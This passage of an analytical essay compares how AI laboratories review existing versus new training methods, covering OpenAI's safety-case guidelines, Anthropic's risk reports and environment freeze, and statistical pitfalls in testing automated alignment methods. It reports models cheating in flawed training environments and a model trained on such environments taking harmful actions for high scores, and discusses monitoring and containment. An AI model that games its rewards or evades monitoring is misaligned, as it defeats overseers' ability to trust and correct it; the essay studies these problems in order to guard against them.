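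This procedure applies to methods already in use, since a team needs a safety case to continue a run as well as to start one. If the invented laboratory adopted it, a run that used method A would need a safety case just as a run that used B would. The laboratory couldn't exempt A for being the older method, as the EU exempts some older AI systems. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how people use the model inside or outside the company. If the laboratory stopped all new runs, it could keep using a model it had already trained with A without writing a safety case under these guidelines.

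None of the procedure's four steps requires a comparison with another method, so runs using method A could pass every year while a safer method B remained unused. The simplest place to add a comparison is the dissent report, whose writer could estimate how the risk would change if the team used the best available alternative.

Giving three people a veto makes the company less likely to approve an unsafe run but more likely to stop a safe one. Suppose each leader, deciding independently, would approve 30% of unsafe runs and veto 10% of safe ones. All three would approve only 2.7% of unsafe runs, but at least one would veto 27% of safe ones. In practice the leaders read the same documents and are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so they would approve more unsafe runs and veto fewer safe ones than in this example. If the laboratory required a case only for runs with B, every mistaken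 veto would stop a run with B.

In thezvi's view, carrying out the guidelines fully would be a great improvement, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about safety cases that work by listing known dangers. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help in judging an existing method, because attempts may be much more common than successes. A laboratory that counted only successes would credit the method with good behaviour that was due to the safeguard.

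By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also said it no longer relied on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. A training team can therefore no longer use good isolation to justify weak monitoring.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on a Greek news site in December, reports that OpenAI's leaders also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Such a rule could force a review of an old, unchanged method because the models it produces had become more capable. The isolation that Anthropic relied on needed a review for this reason.

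How well the rule worked would depend on how companies measured capability. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the other tests missed those gains too, a laboratory could let its models reason for longer, making them much more capable without triggering a review. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

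### Which reviews cover the method in use?

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These reports can show that a current practice has become riskier, even if nobody has proposed a replacement. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters.

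The most detailed review of a method in use covered Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. In some of them, a model could score highly by cheating, or could succeed only by cheating. In April 2026, months before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and examined them. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and returned them to use only after repairs.

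The company then tested what these faults could do if left in place. It trained a model on 80 environments it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model would take harmful actions to get a high score. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several released models. The test resembles the no-action analysis in American environmental law, but it doesn't measure how much harm the faults did in normal training, where only a minority of environments were flawed.

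| Review | Occasion | What it says about the existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o | A failed update | The old version was more balanced, with no measurement |
| Anthropic's post on the test incidents | Access to real systems | Isolation relied on one layer, and over 10% of training environments had faults |
| Anthropic's August risk report | A regular schedule | The misalignment risk is "low", not "very low" |
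| OpenAI's training guidelines | The start or continuation of a run | The run needs its own safety case, without a comparison |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | The predecessor did better on alignment tests |

Anthropic's two documents give the most detail on the risk of continuing with current methods. But a risk rating of "low" would be of little use to reviewers choosing between an existing training method and a new one, because it doesn't show whether the new one would be safer. A side-by-side review would need the same risk estimate for both.

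The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why reviewing a model can't replace reviewing the method used to train it. In the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said it hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. That could be sensible if the reinforcement learning caused the fault and the company has since changed that training. If the fault came from the base model, or if the next run repeats the same training, rejecting the model has not removed the cause.

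### When methods arrive faster than people can examine them

Anthropic froze its training environments partly because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Automatic checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide about each one, and staff could not filter or repair the faulty ones fast enough. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. More reviewers alone would not have solved that problem, and Anthropic decided to tighten the rules for dismissing a warning.

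AI systems can now produce new safety methods too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and others had Anthropic's model Claude develop methods for correcting failures of alignment. The researchers rejected a method if it damaged any of a limited set of capabilities that they had chosen in advance. Anthropic calls the findings encouraging but lists several limits:

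- The failures were narrower than those in models that people use. The researchers did not measure political bias, for example, and some failures may be too rare or too recent for any test to exist.
- An accepted method may have damaged important capabilities that nobody measured.
- Tests such as Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another's behaviour, are only a substitute for evidence from real use.
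- The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The last limit matters most to a laboratory that wants to use such a method in a full training run, because later training could undo the improvement. The changes to GPT-4o, for example, weakened a reward signal that had worked before. The laboratory would need to measure the failure again at the end of training and compare the result with that of a model trained with A and then on the same later tasks.

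Testing many methods creates a further problem, because some that are no better than A will pass by luck. Suppose an automated researcher proposes 200 methods, of which 20 are better than A. The laboratory's test passes 80% of the better ones and 5% of the others. On average, 16 better methods and nine others pass, so more than a third of the passes are false. If the laboratory repeats the test on new cases, about 13 of the 25 methods pass again, and on average fewer than one of those passes is false.

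The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both tests leave out the same capability, a method that damages that capability can pass both, however often they are run. The laboratory could keep some tests hidden from the automated researcher and change them between rounds, so that it can't develop methods that merely suit the tests. Human reviewers could then spend their time on the few methods that pass, and especially on what the tests don't measure.

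Reviewers can't simply hand the job of judging methods to another model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to understand and check this oversight. A model that judges a method may miss the same faults as the similar model that invented it, so the laboratory should also test the judging model with deliberately planted faults.

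If the reviewers still can't keep up, the laboratory has to slow the flow of proposals or let some wait while it keeps training models with A. In the earlier example, with A at 4% a year and a sound B at 1%, each month of delay adds 0.25 units of expected loss. The reviewers should therefore start with the methods that seem likely to correct A's most serious faults, rather than those that arrived first or look most familiar.

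Automatic tests will also reject some good methods. In the example, the first round rejects 175 methods, four of which are better than A. If people examined 25 of the rejected methods at random, they would have a 46% chance of including at least one of the four. A laboratory that repeated this every few months would gradually learn how often its tests reject a better method. It should also retest A in each new round, so that new methods are compared with A's current performance rather than with a score from years ago.
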